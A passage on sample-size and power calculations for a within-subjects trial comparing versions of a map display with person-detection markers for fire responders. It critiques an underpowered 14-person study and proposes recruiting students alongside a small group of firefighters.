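n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 31

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The tester also has to estimate the variation from the same sample, which adds two or three people and brings the total to about 34. Recruiting 36 is convenient because the three versions and the three buildings can each come in six orders, so each participant can have a different one of the 6 × 6 = 36 combinations.

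The trial by Ruan and colleagues had 14 people, which gives only about a 40% chance of detecting a medium effect, even without a correction for multiple tests, so its non-significant results are not evidence that the indicators made no difference. If all three comparisons between versions matter equally and the tester applies the Bonferroni correction, a trial needs about 45 people instead of 34. If each person used only one version, comparing two versions would need about 128 people.

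Even 34 participants may be too few. The 2024 experiment's published statistics imply paired effects on d′ of about 0.47 without confidence information and 0.40 with it. Detecting an effect of 0.40 requires about 52 people. Each of its participants also made 100 decisions per display, so their scores were more precise than scores from 40 spots on a map would be.

Few fire services can spare 52 people, but students can take part in the main comparison if the task does not require professional knowledge. A small group of responders can look for faults that students would miss. If four out of ten firefighters open the picture behind a false "person" marker and still accept the marker, the designer knows to examine that picture, although the trial hasn't measured the average benefit of evidence.
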